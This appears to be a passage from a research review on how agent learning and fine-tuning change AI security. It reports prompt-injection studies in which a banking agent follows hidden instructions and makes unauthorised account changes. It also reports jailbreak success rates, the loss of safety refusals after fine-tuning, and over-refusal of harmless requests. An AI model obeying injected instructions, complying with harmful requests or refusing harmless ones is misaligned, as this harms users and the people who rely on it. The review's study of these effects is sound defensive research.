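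Li and Zhu used the model Qwen 3.7 Flash in a simulated bank with 15 kinds of task. The agent first attempted 22 tasks, and each learning method received the same record of these attempts. SkillOpt turned the record into a page of written instructions. ReasoningBank turned it into a store of lessons, and the agent retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. Li and Zhu then tested the agents on new versions of the tasks, with about 400 attacked attempts per method. They ran the whole process, including the learning, three times.

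The model's weights never changed, and neither did its Lipschitz constant as a function of its prompt. Any change in security had to come from the text that learning added to the prompt. To find out how, Li and Zhu split the attack success rate into two factors:

attack success = exposure × success once exposed.

Exposure is the share of attacked attempts in which the agent reads the hidden instructions. The formula is exact here because no attack succeeded unless the agent had read them.

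| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Exposure | Success once exposed | Attack success | Unauthorised account changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 74.1% | 0.820 | 0.605 | 0.496 | 0.583 |
| SkillOpt | 83.7% | 0.943 | 0.562 | 0.530 | 0.685 |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9% | 0.802 | 0.591 | 0.474 | 0.595 |

With SkillOpt, the agent completed more tasks and attacks succeeded slightly more often, entirely because exposure was higher. If only exposure had changed, the attack success rate would have risen to 0.943 × 0.605 = 0.571, but attacks succeeded less often once the agent was exposed, which cancelled about half of that increase.

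The success rate could have fallen without the agent becoming more resistant, because the new exposures may have come from tasks where the attack was less likely to work. If the attacks that already reached the agent kept succeeding 60.5% of the time, a success rate of about 28% among the newly exposed attempts would bring the average down to 56.2%.

The extra exposure most likely came from SkillOpt's instructions to check past transactions and relevant files before acting. The agent read something in 97.0% of attacked attempts, up from 86.7%. Checking first is sensible and probably helped with the ordinary tasks, but it also exposed the agent to more hidden instructions.

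The results varied a lot between the three runs. The table shows changes in percentage points from the agent without learning.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, tasks completed | +11.1 | +15.6 | +2.2 |
| SkillOpt, exposure | +4.4 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| SkillOpt, attack success | −7.4 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| SkillOpt, unauthorised changes | +0.7 | +12.2 | +17.8 |
| ReasoningBank, tasks completed | +8.9 | +11.1 | +15.6 |
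| ReasoningBank, attack success | −3.0 | −1.5 | −2.2 |

SkillOpt's third run had the smallest gain in capability and the largest rise in attack success, which suggests that attack success doesn't rise in fixed proportion to capability. ReasoningBank gained 11.9 points of capability on average while attack success fell by 2.2. Li and Zhu conclude that the drift in security depends on the learning method and isn't an inevitable result of greater capability. Their data support this but come from one model, one simulated bank and a single round of learning.

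ReasoningBank's result is only mildly reassuring. Unauthorised changes rose slightly, and when Li and Zhu replaced the lessons with generic text for three of the nine attack goals, attacks succeeded 5.9 points more often with the real lessons. The generic text was shorter, so the comparison is rough. The capability gains also depend partly on three kinds of task whose scoring rules Li and Zhu had repaired. Without those tasks, the gains shrink to 2.8 points for SkillOpt and 6.5 for ReasoningBank.

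A third method, Agent Workflow Memory, made the agent look secure by making it less capable. Attack success was only 0.195, but the agent completed just 31.9% of its ordinary tasks. In 70% of all attempts, it wrote its actions out as text instead of calling the bank's tools, so nothing happened. When Li and Zhu removed the formatting tags responsible and left the rest of the learned text alone, task completion rose to 75.6% and attack success to 0.575. Forgetting could have the opposite effect in the image experiments, making a network look fragile.

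### Small perturbations in a language model

The other case is closer to the image experiments, because Liu and colleagues changed the model's weights and most of their attacks were small perturbations to its embeddings. Their method, AdvCL, includes the adversarial training that slightly reduced forgetting in their 3-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2. It also includes a penalty that stops the current task's internal representations from clustering too tightly, and a second kind of perturbation that moves them towards the previous task's representations.

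The model learned six tasks in this order: detecting anger in tweets, classifying emotions, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarising articles and writing headlines. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that trains only small matrices added to the original weights. They then measured performance with and without attacks. Each score is an average across the six tasks, using accuracy for the first four and word overlap with a reference text for the last two. The figures for when the model first learned each task are calculated from the final scores and backward transfer, which is the average change in a task's score after the model learns later tasks. Backward transfer is multiplied by 5/6 because it covers only the first five of the six tasks.

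| Training | Clean, when first learned | Clean, at the end | Attacked, when first learned | Attacked, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 57.0 | 55.2 | 43.7 | 37.5 |
| EWC | 57.2 | 55.4 | 43.3 | 36.6 |
| Replay | 55.7 | 55.6 | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvCL | 56.3 | 56.6 | 44.6 | 44.2 |

Without protection, the average score fell by about 2 points on clean inputs and 6 under attack. The image classifiers that kept their clean accuracy but lost their robustness showed the same pattern, with a larger gap. AdvCL prevented nearly all of the loss. When the tasks were new, its model was only about 1 point more robust than the unprotected one, so most of its final advantage came from keeping its robustness.

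Plain replay also prevented most of the loss, although it stored only 2% of each old task's examples and used no adversarial training. The model can evidently learn the later tasks without becoming that much more fragile. Some of the loss could still come from forgetting, which can leave answers only just correct and therefore easier to overturn. Liu and colleagues didn't measure margins or Lipschitz constants, so their results can't show whether the model's outputs became steeper.

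They also compared clean and attacked scores across all their methods and found no simple trade-off. Most of AdvCL's parts raised both scores when added to an existing method. Replay with adversarial training did best, at 57.89 clean and 45.75 under attack. The clustering penalty alone was an exception, leaving the clean score almost unchanged and lowering the attacked score from 37.47 to 36.24. In a second task order, full AdvCL raised the clean score from 53.15 to 56.09 and the score under PGD from 32.34 to 42.12.

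These attacks are very different from what a user could type. When Liu and colleagues replaced each perturbed embedding with the nearest real token, they recovered the original text every time. Only one of the five attacks changed actual words, and the paper reports the average over all five. Three of the others use perturbations of the same size as those in AdvCL's adversarial training, which favours AdvCL.

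### Fine-tuning and adversarial prompts

In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues tested resistance to adversarial prompts, texts designed to get past a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on six datasets and attacked each version with three automated methods.

| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
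| None | 18.8% | 68.0% |
| General instructions | 20.4% | 67.9% |
| Engineering | 20.0% | 68.1% |
| Law | 21.7% | 68.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 68.0% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 42.5% | 67.1% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 61.7% | 66.5% |

Scores on the knowledge test, which controls for general damage to the model, barely changed. Training on harmful answers greatly weakened the model's resistance, but this is hardly a side effect of learning something else, since the data taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

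The effects of ordinary data are so small that they may be due to chance. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 80 requests per attack, or 240 attempts in total, which would mean that successes rose from 45 to between 48 and 52. The specialist datasets were also small, with about 500 to 1,100 examples each, so the model may not have learned much from them.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found much larger effects after longer training. They taught models three harmless tasks (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples of each task. They then sent the models 240 undisguised harmful requests. On average, Mistral-7B's compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, Llama-3-8B's from 5.8% to 33.5%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 2.1% to 8.5%.

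The main comparison covers three of the orders. One remedy was to train the model on written responses to 500 safety examples, in which harmful requests were refused and harmless ones answered. The other was to train it to reproduce the original model's outputs on the same examples. "Harmless refused" is the share of refusals among harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
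|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With written responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With the original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Fine-tuning on the new tasks made both models refuse fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones. That looks more like a general shift towards compliance than greater sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. Models trained with either remedy performed about as well on the new tasks, so learning them doesn't require losing safety. The remedies used slightly more training steps, but a control run with the same number of steps and without safety training still ended at 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama.

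The loss also doesn't depend on varied training data. Training on three successive batches of coding examples, which together contained a third of the data, raised compliance with harmful requests by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, attribute this kind of loss to ordinary forgetting and find that a replay method based on stored outputs worked best against it. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports a steeper decline. The safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5 and 43.6 over three successive rounds of specialist training. A method that protects safety-related directions in the weights kept the score at 85.2, and performance in the new fields stayed within 1.3 points of unprotected training.

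Safety training doesn't always fade this quickly. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four agents to avoid risky actions, such as deleting files without asking, and then trained them to be more helpful. The agents kept 84% of the safety gain on average. However, the requests were mostly legitimate, so the result concerns careful behaviour rather than resistance to attack. Safer agents were also consistently less helpful, even though the training data included examples that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

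### Safety tests before and after an update

A safety test evaluates a model as it is at the time of testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the results stop being valid once a model learns from its users. It suggests setting limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, re-testing it automatically if it exceeds them, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned.

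Li and Zhu's audit found that adding SkillOpt's instructions raised the rate of unauthorised account changes by 10 points without changing the model's weights. This suggests that the essay defines the problem too narrowly, since it covers only weight changes and sets aside memories and retrieved documents, which are easier to delete. A new memory or instruction file is therefore also a reason to re-test an agent.

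Testing the effect of each update separately isn't enough either. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama learned the same three tasks in every possible order, and its final compliance with harmful requests ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. In one Mistral sequence, compliance rose from 52.1% to 65.4% and 72.9%, then fell to 57.9% after the last task. Scores on the new tasks would not have revealed these final compliance rates, which could only be found by testing the final model's responses to harmful requests.

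Safety tests of fine-tuned models are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models fine-tuned on five harmless datasets, with safety measured after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then improved, so a developer's conclusion would have depended on when training stopped. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as before fine-tuning.

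Some apparent losses of safety were scoring errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. A useful re-test would repeat the fine-tuning several times, check that the answers make sense, and include harmless requests to catch a model that has become safer only by refusing more. For agents, it would also report how often the agent encounters an attack separately from how often the attack then succeeds. Companies often update their models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out, so outside testers may not know when a re-test is due.
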